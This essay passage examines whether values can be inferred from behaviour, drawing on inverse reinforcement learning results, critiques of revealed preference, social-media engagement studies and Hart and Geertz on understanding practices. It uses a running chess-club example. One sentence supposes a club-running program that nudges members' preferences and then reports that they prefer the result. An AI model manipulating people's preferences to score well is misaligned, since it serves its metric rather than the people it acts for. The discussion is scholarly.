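In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu and colleagues had programs learn from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. One program had learned a reward mixed up with the way the intact body moved, and it failed completely. Another had learned to separate the underlying reward from the shaping, and it worked out how to crawl. The proof that this separation works covers only cases in which the result of each action is certain and the reward depends only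 on where the agent is, not on what it does there. The members of a chess club care about what they do in the hall, so the proof would not cover them.

### A known reference point

The observer can also remove the ambiguity by assuming something about the rewards she gets from certain actions. In the small example, her behaviour gives three numbers, the odds between the two options in each place, but there are six rewards to find. The three missing numbers, one for each place, correspond to the three potentials that shaping leaves free.

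Economists often supply the missing information by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serial fiction, where the researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on. That seems reasonable. For the chess club, the observer might similarly assume that every way of ending the evening early is worth zero, whether she stays in, leaves after a chat or resigns.

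Only one set of rewards then fits: 5 for playing a game out, −2 for sitting down and −0.2 for going to the club. If the original rewards were the true ones, the observer has inferred the reward for the game correctly and the other two incorrectly, even though all three together fit her choices perfectly. Sitting down appears to have a reward of −2 because the assumption leaves out the pleasure of the chat she gives up. Rawat and Rust warn that an anchor is "far from innocuous" for this reason, and that a wrong one can also lead to wrong predictions about new circumstances.

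Rawat and Rust report a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that uses a slightly different assumption. If the observer knows of a policy whose average reward is zero in every state, exactly one reward function fits the person's behaviour. For instance, the observer might know that the person would gain nothing on average by tossing a coin to choose between her two options, whatever state she was in.

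Her choices show that she likes a game more than a chat, and by how much, but not how far above zero she values either one. Someone has to decide where zero is, perhaps by asking her, and if they put it in the wrong place, the method will give a single answer that is precise but mistaken.

An observer who only wants to make certain predictions may not need to know the true rewards. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same whichever of the rival reward functions is right. In the chess club, for example, a new £10 prize for finishing a game adds the same amount to the same action under both the original and the shaped rewards, and it does not change what each action leads to. Both sets of rewards therefore still give the same prediction of what she will do.

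### When nobody knows how well she chooses

Everything so far assumes that the member chooses well, or at least that her mistakes follow a known pattern. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, $R$, and a planner, $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, foresight, biases and lapses. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows her complete policy and can predict everything she will do.

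Even then, very different pairs fit her choices. She may be rational and love chess. Her planner then picks the action with the highest total value, and the original rewards in the table explain what she does on Thursdays.

Or she may hate chess and be perfectly anti-rational, meaning that her planner always picks the action with the lowest total reward. Each of her rewards is the original with its sign reversed, so playing a game out brings −5 and resigning brings 0. She goes to the club, sits down and plays because these are the worst things she could do by her own values. Because both the rewards and the planner are reversed, her behaviour is the same in every detail.

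She may also value nothing and act from fixed habit. In that case, her planner produces the same policy for any reward function, so her reward can be zero everywhere.

For every policy and every reward function, there is some planner, or way of turning values into choices, that would produce that policy from that reward function. Even a complete record of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no set of values. A machine acting on that person's behalf could make serious mistakes as a result. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

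New environments don't help to separate these explanations, although the broken heating helped earlier. The rational lover of chess and the anti-rational hater of chess respond in the same way to the broken heating and to everything else, because picking the lowest total of the reversed rewards always means picking the highest total of the original ones. The person of habit can't be ruled out this way either. Real habits persist when circumstances change, but Armstrong and Mindermann's version is a complete list of what to do in every situation, including "stay in when the heating fails", so watching her somewhere new only reveals more of the list.

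### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

The anti-rational chess hater sounds contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity does not work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, the most general version of Occam's razor they know of.

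Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all her behaviour is a million characters long. Any planner and reward function that together explain her behaviour must then total at least roughly a million characters, because adding the short instruction "apply this planner to this reward" turns them into a program that reproduces it.

The explanation from habit is very close to this minimum, because it consists of the program for her behaviour plus a brief instruction to ignore rewards. An equally simple explanation gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. On that account she never makes a mistake, and she wanted to lose her rook when she lost it. Reversing the true explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so the hater explanation is about as simple as the lover explanation.

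Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complicated than explanations from habit or self-hatred, because it has to include her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to contain that difference and many others like it. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one. They offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the rest of their argument. But even if it is false, the true explanation is at best as simple as the others, and a preference for simplicity cannot choose between equally simple explanations.

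The result depends on the programming language. In a language where the two characters "00" stand for the true planner and reward function, the true explanation would easily be the shortest. But someone would have to know the answer already to design such a language.

### What the replies assume

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the most natural objection, which is that people constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and often agree. When Ben reaches for the anchovies, nobody wonders whether he is trying to get the thing he wants least. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

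If people share such a model of one another, programmers could try to give it to a machine. This works well against the anti-rational chess hater, an explanation no sane observer would take seriously, but less well on finer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A shared model may not settle whether a member who buys an endgame book every winter is dedicated or overrates what books can do for her. People who start from the same assumption will also agree when it is wrong.

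People can learn about one another's values by asking as well as by watching. Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that speech is also behaviour, and that an observer has to assume something about it, for instance that people usually mean what they say, before it counts as evidence. That is true, but most people would accept this assumption much more readily than a complete theory of human bias.

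Another reply is that an observer can learn someone's biases from tasks whose goals are known. In a tournament game the member presumably wants to win, so her blunders are evidence of how far she looks ahead and which pieces she forgets. The observer could then allow for these weaknesses when working out what she wants from the club. Armstrong and Mindermann call a related 2019 attempt promising. It starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts that planner to fit a systematically irrational agent.

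This relies on two assumptions that her moves do not establish. The first is that she is trying to win, but some players would rather lose with a beautiful sacrifice than grind out a draw. The second is that she plans her evenings the way she plans her moves, but someone who constantly overlooks knights might easily manage her time and money very well.

Some cognitive scientists hope to treat many biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and computing power, which would reduce the number of planners an observer has to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it would require human goals to roughly match evolution's, which they do not.

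A known reference point doesn't solve this problem, even if it deals well with shaping. If a policy brings her zero reward on average, it still does when every reward changes sign, so the reference point fits both someone who loves chess and someone who hates it.

None of this makes value learning hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will be sufficient. But the theorem shows that these assumptions must come from outside the record of behaviour, and that a program which appears to work without them has them built in.

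### When the model of the person is wrong

A wrong model of the person can be worse than ambiguity, which at least leaves a careful observer unsure. With a wrong model, the observer can become certain of something false, and more data makes this worse.

Suppose the member leaves at ten every Thursday to catch the last bus, and the observer knows nothing about the bus. The observer considers two explanations. If she loves long games, the probability that she leaves at ten is 0.2, and if they bore her, it is 0.6. Each early departure triples the odds in favour of boredom, so an observer who started at even odds reaches 243 to 1 after five Thursdays.

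In a 2017 essay on model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned about programs that incorrectly model a person's options, information, biases or long-term plans. A student who works every night for an exam may dislike nearly all of it, and a program that doesn't account for the exam will misread why she works. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar complaint about the assumption of noisy rationality, which treats mistakes as random. When a person repeats the same mistake, a program that uses this assumption interprets the mistake as something she wants.

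Researchers have since studied several particular ways of getting the person wrong.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest, but the hospital's data leave out blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. An equally plausible explanation is that the doctors are right and the data are incomplete.

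The method estimates how much information must be missing from the data if the experts chose well, but does not try to recover that information. It first finds the one reward function that best explains everyone's actions from the recorded facts. It then keeps that function fixed and looks for the smallest extra adjustments, separate for each patient or journey, that would make the remaining actions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest the experts knew something important that is not in the data.

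Benac and colleagues first tested this on simulated journeys where they had hidden the reason for each turn. The adjustments had an average size of 1.2 when one hidden fact determined a single turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. So the measure increased with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition from the program.

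They also used real records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Given all the recorded variables, the standard method matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments averaged 5.6. Given only the time, it matched 55%, and the adjustments averaged 13.7. Adding a few variables that predicted very little left the average almost unchanged, at 13.6.

After the adjustments, the program matched about 90% of the clinicians' actions in every version. The method chooses each patient's adjustments after seeing what the clinicians did, so this match is limited evidence that it works. The link between the size of the adjustments and the missing information is better evidence.

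But it cannot show that the experts were right. Benac and colleagues assume from the start that the choices are near-optimal, and say that someone who trusted the data more than the doctors would prefer the other explanation. If a clinician made poor decisions at the end of a night shift, the method would attribute them to information missing from the data. At the chess club, an observer who trusted the member completely would suspect a hidden reason every time she avoided a strong opponent, even when she had just lost her nerve.

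### Limited attention

A person may also have all the relevant facts in front of her but fail to notice some of them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. Each driver leaves out some objects, weighing the usefulness of a fuller picture against the effort of keeping more in mind. Each is also biased towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object.

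Banerjee and colleagues ran their first tests on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice that could make a car slide sideways. They simulated 100 journeys by a driver who tended to overlook ice and drove over two icy patches about equally often. They then gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning program the journeys and the driver's actual goal, and let it add a reward for driving on ice, allow for random error and change the discount factor.

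The program still could not reproduce the driving. Its best imitation was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and drove over the first patch of ice while mostly avoiding the second. It had no way to represent a driver who has not noticed the ice, so it modelled the driver as liking ice and added a lot of noise. A program of this kind might likewise infer from the chess club's games that a careless player likes losing knights.

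Banerjee and colleagues then tried to infer the biases themselves. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and 125 journeys for each. The estimates were good for ice and cones and worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even drivers inclined to overlook parked cars have to pay attention to them, so the bias rarely affects their driving. A real bias can therefore leave almost no trace in behaviour when the person has a strong reason to overcome it.

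A larger test used ten traffic scenes from recordings of real roads. The method reliably recovered three biases in 215 simulated drivers, using 80 short journeys per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The researchers gave the method the drivers' rewards, so the result is encouraging for learning biases from tasks with known goals. They leave the harder problem of inferring rewards and biases together to future work. The drivers were also simulated to fit the theory, and real people may be distracted in ways that the theory does not include.

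### People who are still learning what they like

Most of these methods assume that the person already knows what she wants. But in her first year at the club, the woman with the endgame books might have tried five-minute games, slow games and the county league team without knowing which she would enjoy. An observer who treated that year as evidence of settled preferences would get a confused idea of what she wanted.

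In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically what an observer can infer in this situation from two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. If the member learns in this way, the observer can find her favourite option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. In the simplest setting, where the same choice comes up repeatedly, the total loss from following these guesses is at most her own total loss plus one, on a scale where the best option is worth one more than the worst.

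The observer cannot count on learning anything else about the learner's preferences. The proof uses a learner who picks the same option every time. If she always picks slow games, she might love them and get nothing from any other kind, or she might like all kinds equally and never bother to change. Both would produce the same record, so any guess will be badly wrong in one case or the other, however long the record grows.

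The other learner follows the noisy formula and gradually improves her estimates of what each option is worth. She still sometimes chooses her second and third favourites, and how often she picks each option shows how she ranks them and how strongly she prefers one to another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error then falls towards zero, as long as no option becomes vanishingly rare. The guarantee weakens for options she hardly ever picks. It also requires that the observer know how noisy her choices are and that her estimates approach a true reward that existed from the start.

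So a member who makes mistakes can reveal more of her preferences than one who has perfected her routine. By her eleventh year, the woman with the endgame books may play only slow games. The observer can be fairly confident that slow games are her favourite, but would have to look at her first year, when her choices were still unsettled, for any sign of what she would choose if the club stopped holding them.

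## The case that choosing something is different from valuing it

An observer could infer the member's ranking of her options without error and still not know what she values. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known argument for this in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He complained that economists gave each person a single ranking and expected it to describe her choices, her welfare and her opinion of what ought to be done. One ranking can describe all three only if they never differ, and Sen thought they often do.

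### Acting against one's own welfare

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If news of someone's torture makes me ill and I try to stop it, I act out of sympathy, and I will feel better if I succeed. If the news leaves me no worse off but I try to stop the torture because I think it is wrong, I act out of commitment. A person acting out of commitment may choose something she believes is worse for her than another available option.

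He illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. That reply would be fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, since he would then have enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one. His anger suggests that he would have chosen the small apple out of politeness while still wanting the large one.

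The woman with the endgame books could be in a similar position. Suppose she comes to the club on wet Thursdays only because she promised her father, and would have a nicer evening at home. An observer who infers her welfare from her choices will think the club makes her happier than staying in, and a program acting on that conclusion might sign her up for Tuesdays as well.

An economist can reply that she evidently prefers keeping her promise to having a nice evening, so she is still getting what she most prefers. Sen answers that anyone can define a person's interests so that she furthers them whatever she does, but then no evidence could count against the claim that she pursues her interests. The wider definition also doesn't help the observer tell a woman who loves the club from one who is keeping her word. If the club closed, the first would lose something she cares about, while the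 second might be relieved.

### The polite guest

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that the meaning of a choice can depend on what other options were available. A dinner guest is passed a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. So she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which breaks Samuelson's rule of consistency. Yet she isn't confused, since in both cases she wants an apple and doesn't want to be greedy.

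A chooser can also learn something from the menu. Sen imagines someone who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He learns something about his host from the extra option.

The usual defence is to describe the options more finely. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains become different options, which the guest ranks consistently. This works, but the observer has to know that being the last apple matters and being the greenest one does not. On a crowded Thursday, the woman with the endgame books might leave the last free board to a newcomer, and an observer who knew nothing about manners could conclude that crowds put her off chess. The observer also can't treat every difference between two menus as important, because then no two choices would ever conflict, and no choice would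 help to predict another.

### A ranking without reasons

Sen was writing about economics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a broader case against what they call the preferentist approach to AI, which treats a person's preferences as an adequate representation of her values and tries to satisfy those preferences.

One objection to treating preferences as values is that a preference is a very thin concept, because it only ranks two options. The ranking could represent a disposition to choose one option, liking it more, or a considered judgement in its favour. Values are usually thick concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, which both describe and evaluate. People judge their options using these concepts and form their preferences from those judgements.

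Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling this in three stages. Suppose the member could spend an evening playing the county champion or coaching two beginners. She first evaluates each option by separate standards, such as how much it would challenge her and how much good it would do. She then tries to weigh the standards against each other. Finally she makes a decision, which is the only stage the observer sees.

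Sometimes people can't weigh their options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who has to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not think them equally good. She still has to stay or go, and either choice will look like a preference. Describing her values with a utility function rules out this kind of indecision, because the function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

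The missing reasons matter most when circumstances change. If the member avoids five-minute games because they leave her no time to think, she won't want to play them online either. But if she avoids them because arthritis makes it hard to hit the clock, she might enjoy the online version. The club has never played online, so its record fits both explanations. In principle, a program could work backwards through all three stages from her decisions to her standards, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest that programs could instead learn what evaluative concepts mean from human writing, which would make testimony part of the method.

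*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preference data mix values with other influences on behaviour, such as impulse, social pressure, addiction and fads. If someone puts her career before relationships, the data look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. The paper also objects that a preference ordering leaves out justification. It can't easily express that a person values honesty because it enables trust, or looks after her health so that she can be there for her children. When two groups disagree about free speech, their rankings make the dispute look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer.

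Some of these objections go too far. De Font-Reaulx's formula, for example, records that Miriam values a vaccination for the sake of avoiding flu, and it derives this partly from her choices. So a model built on preferences can represent reasons of the form "in order to". A reason such as "because I promised" is harder to represent, because it concerns the past and acting on it may not bring about any good result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a standard reward function can express a wish to keep a promise only if the designer includes the promise in the description of each situation. The complaint about mixing is harder to answer, because more data of the same kind would contain the same mixture.

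Edelman and colleagues want to replace bare preferences with "thick models of value", which build in some account of what can count as a value. In one version, values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental, and they are collected through interviews. This definition would exclude acquiring wealth but include whatever someone wanted the wealth for. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

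*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with a system partly creates people's preferences, so a system judged only by whether it satisfies those preferences could do well by changing them. A program that ran the club might nudge members towards five-minute games because they were easier to schedule, and then correctly report that members preferred them.

### Paying for a product to disappear

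Social media gives critics their best evidence that people can use something heavily without being glad it exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with American college students about TikTok and Instagram. Real money depended on the students' answers, and the payment rule was designed to make honest answers in their interest.

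The students answered three questions. First, they said how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Next, they gave an amount for deactivating it if the other participants at their university were doing the same. Finally, they said whether they would want payment for a deactivation covering all the participants, themselves included, or would give up money to bring it about. The researchers said they would carry out this mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

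*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that the average TikTok user valued four weeks of access at $55 with the existing network and $39 with a smaller one. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok deactivated for everyone on campus, and the figure rose to $43 when the researchers included students who did not use it. When the researchers asked users who wanted the platform gone why they were still on it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

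So the $55 mostly measures how unpleasant it would be to leave TikTok while the others stayed. Each student had good reason to stay because the others were there, but many would have been happier if nobody had been. A chess club could have the same problem if every member paid for an official rating because opponents look down on players without one. The observer would see from the accounts that members eagerly buy ratings, even though the members might all vote to abolish them.

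The students could have been expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people on their phones. In a 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with map apps, which do little harm to people who don't use them. Students still put a large positive value on map apps when deciding for everyone. A general dislike of apps is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a particular dislike of TikTok remains possible. Participants in the Instagram experiment thought on average that the mass deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening, so some may have answered carelessly. But those who thought it more likely wanted the platform gone more strongly, which suggests that doubt did not produce the result. The student sample is a more serious limit, since people on a campus may feel more pressure to join in than people elsewhere.

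### What people click on and what they ask for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared behaviour with stated wishes more directly. The algorithm of Twitter, now called X, chose posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed together and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

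The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the recent tweets typically varied. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Users said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet earlier experiments inside Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets.

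These results only modestly support the distinction between choosing and valuing. Across all tweets, political or not, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement gave some indication of what they wanted. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets according to what that person had asked to see. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility. But hostility fell almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people ask for on reflection can therefore be calmer than what they click on and still be one-sided. Milli and colleagues caution that they had few tweets to choose from, and that about half of those came from the engagement algorithm.

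### A user with two selves

People may spend longer on a service that they do not particularly want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a user to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. Even a kind host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping that the host will take it away. Similarly, Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, but which judges their happiness by what they do.

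In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She consumes items one at a time, such as videos, posts or, at the chess club, five-minute games. With probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness, an item hooks the impulsive self and she goes straight on to another without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing. While it does, an item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average, and afterwards an item is worth nothing. Consuming an item also means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

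The reflective self gets something out of $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$. If she comes at all, her expected number of items $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ to her reflective self are therefore

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a five-minute game is worth 3 to the member and takes time worth 1 to her. With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0$ she plays two games on average, and her benefit is 4. The club then changes something, perhaps how it pairs opponents, and she starts to play four games. The observer sees the same four games whether the change has helped or harmed her. If the games have become more lastingly interesting, so that $q$ is 0.75, her benefit has doubled to 8. If instead each narrow defeat makes her demand a rematch before she has thought about it, so that $p$ is two-thirds,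 her benefit has fallen to 2.

If the club makes the games even harder to stop playing, she plays more of them until $p$ reaches 0.8, when she averages six games and her benefit is zero. Any further increase in $p$ would make the evening a net loss, so her reflective self foresees this and keeps her at home. The observer would think her enthusiasm had grown steadily until the week she quit.

The time people spend watching can be a misleading sign of value even when they aren't acting on impulse. They may watch a long series of instructional videos for an hour because it takes that long to reach what they could have learned from a short video in five minutes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. If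 no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the benefit to the user.

Other data can separate the cases that session length cannot. The content is probably moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, if many users leave as soon as the platform suggests a break, or if more of them add break reminders to their feeds. A platform could also ask people after each session how they felt about the time they spent. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

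### The reply from richer choices

Someone who favours inferring values from choices can accept these findings and cite them as support. Bursztyn and colleagues discovered the students' wish to be rid of TikTok by offering them a choice involving money. Users also make choices when they add break reminders to their own feeds, accept payment to quit, or delete their accounts. On this view, the earlier observers looked at too few kinds of choice, and researchers should offer people more of them.

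The reply works well for TikTok. A student who wants $55 to quit TikTok by herself and would pay $24 for everyone to quit hasn't contradicted herself, because she is comparing different outcomes. Bursztyn and colleagues stress that even perfectly rational people with perfect self-control can fall into the trap. An observer can take both choices at face value and infer a single ranking from them, with a campus without TikTok at the top and being the only student without it at the bottom.

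It works less well for the Twitter study, where Milli and colleagues found the gap by asking users a question. It also helps little with Sen's guest, whose choices make sense only to an observer who already knows about manners.

A harder problem arises when a person's choices really conflict. Suppose that at eight o'clock the member asks the organiser not to let her play after ten, and at ten she talks him out of it. Both are choices, and each overrules the other. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without deriving it from behaviour, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That assumption isn't always right. She might make the request at eight out of guilt, because she thinks serious players go to bed early, and the games after ten might be the part of the week she loves most.

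### Deciding which choices count

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel made the most systematic attempt to settle such conflicts while still relying on choice. They describe each decision by the options open to the person and by its ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect what she picks but should not affect anyone's judgement of what is good for her. Examples include the order of the options, which one is the default, and when she has to decide.

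Their rule is that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Suppose the member can go home at ten, at midnight or at four in the morning. At eight she would choose ten o'clock, and at ten she would choose midnight, but both times she would reject four in the morning if she could leave earlier. The rule therefore puts four in the morning last, but it doesn't rank ten o'clock against midnight, because she would choose each over the other at different times.

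The resulting ranking never contains a cycle, even for someone whose choices do. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, she could never choose any of them from a menu of all three, yet she would have to choose something. But the ranking has gaps where her choices conflict, which is where an observer most needs help.

To fill some of these gaps, Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to set aside choices made under distorting conditions. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. The visitors want to cross safely but have failed to take in the facts, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what is good for them. Similarly, if the hall clock is an hour slow, the observer can disregard the member's decision at ten to stay for another game, because she thought it was nine.

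Edelman and colleagues object that the theory of preference cannot determine which conditions are ancillary, so someone has to decide using ideas about human flourishing and authenticity from outside the theory. They add that these corrections only remove suspect choices, and that deciding which comparisons to offer people already requires some theory of what values are.

The objection is weaker for the slow clock than for temptation. Almost everyone agrees that a choice based on a factual mistake is poor evidence of what someone values, so the observer needs only a modest assumption to set it aside. But a member who wants one more game at ten o'clock may fully understand her situation. Her eagerness may be distorting her judgement, or it may be part of loving chess. Deciding between these requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, and her other choices can't settle it unless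 someone has already decided which of them to trust.

Even if we could filter out every choice made under distorting conditions, Sen's problem of commitment would remain, because people also keep promises when they are thinking clearly.

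## The case that a practice is understood by taking part in it

People who keep a promise treat having made it as a reason to act. People who accept a rule treat it as a reason in a similar way, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought an observer could predict their behaviour quite well without recognising this. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines someone who has watched a traffic light long enough to say that when it turns red, the traffic will probably stop. The observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping.

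The drivers see the rule from what Hart calls the internal point of view. They use the rule to decide what to do and to criticise one another. The observer may notice that drivers shout at anyone who ignores a red light, and learn to predict the shouting. But if he describes only what he can observe, he leaves out the drivers' belief that they have good reason to shout.

Hart says the same of games such as chess. At a chess club, players don't move bishops straight up the board, and they rarely open by pushing an edge pawn. The observer can learn that these regularities differ, because a player who moves a bishop that way has to put it back, while a player who pushes the edge pawn gets a slightly worse position. But to call the restriction on bishops a rule, the observer has to say how the players regard a breach, as well as what usually happens after one.

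Hart allows for an observer who reports that a group accepts certain rules but does not accept them himself. This observer has to understand the group's internal point of view, but does not have to share it. Pomona College's *Hart's positivism*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a society that forbids people to say "rooster" three times in the morning. A visitor could break this rule without feeling guilty, but would probably have to mention the members' feelings about it to describe it as a rule.

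Hart also points out that some people in any society follow its rules only to stay out of trouble. One member of the club might never cheat because he would hate to win that way, and another because the club would expel him. If neither ever gets a safe opportunity to cheat, their records will look the same.

### Which acts are the same

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the philosopher Peter Winch argued that an observer needs the participants' rules even to say when two people have done the same thing. In chess, a player can make the same move by pushing a pawn two squares or by writing the move on a postcard to a distant opponent. Straightening a knight that someone's sleeve has knocked looks like a move but is not one. The observer's record of the club's games therefore already depends on the players' rules, because someone who knew chess decided which hand movements to write down.

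Winch allowed social scientists to use terms that participants don't know, as long as those terms connect with things the participants understand. An economist, for example, may explain what shopkeepers do with a technical term that connects with things they understand, such as money and profit.

In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink to make fun of it. A camera would record the same movement each time. A "thin description" reports only the movement, while a "thick description" explains what each boy is doing.

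A player at the club might leave a rook where her opponent can take it because she has overlooked the threat or is sacrificing the rook for an attack. She might also be letting a nine-year-old win, or imitating a clubmate's famous blunder to make people laugh. An observer can usually tell an oversight from a sacrifice by her next few moves, and may be able to tell from her games against adults that she was letting the child win. But to understand the joke, the observer would have to know about the blunder and that the members still talk about it.

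Misdescribing an act can have serious consequences. Geertz recounts an informant's 1968 story about Morocco in 1912. Robbers from a rebel tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of the stolen goods, so he and a friendly sheikh took an armed party and seized the tribe's sheep. The tribesmen rode out to fight, but when they saw who had taken the sheep, they understood the seizure as a claim for compensation and agreed to pay 500 animals. When Cohen came back with his sheep, the French authorities could not believe his account. They accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

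Geertz thought that "culture is public because meaning is", so an outsider can learn what a wink or a Moroccan sheep raid means. By definition, only a native can give a first-order interpretation of a culture, since it is the native's own. Anthropologists interpret those interpretations, and they aim to converse with the people they study, not to become like them.

Ryle and Geertz seem to have disagreed about what such an interpretation starts from. According to *A confusion of tongues* (Descombes, 2002), Ryle's thick description is a thin one with added information about how or why someone acted, whereas Geertz thought that anthropologists never have thin descriptions to begin with. The club's records support Geertz's view, because even "she moved her rook" uses the players' idea of a move.

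### Paying a child to play chess

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had long questioned any social theory that does not give a central place to people's beliefs, intentions and choices, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In *After Virtue* (1981) he went further than Hart or Geertz by arguing that outsiders also have trouble seeing what is good about an activity.

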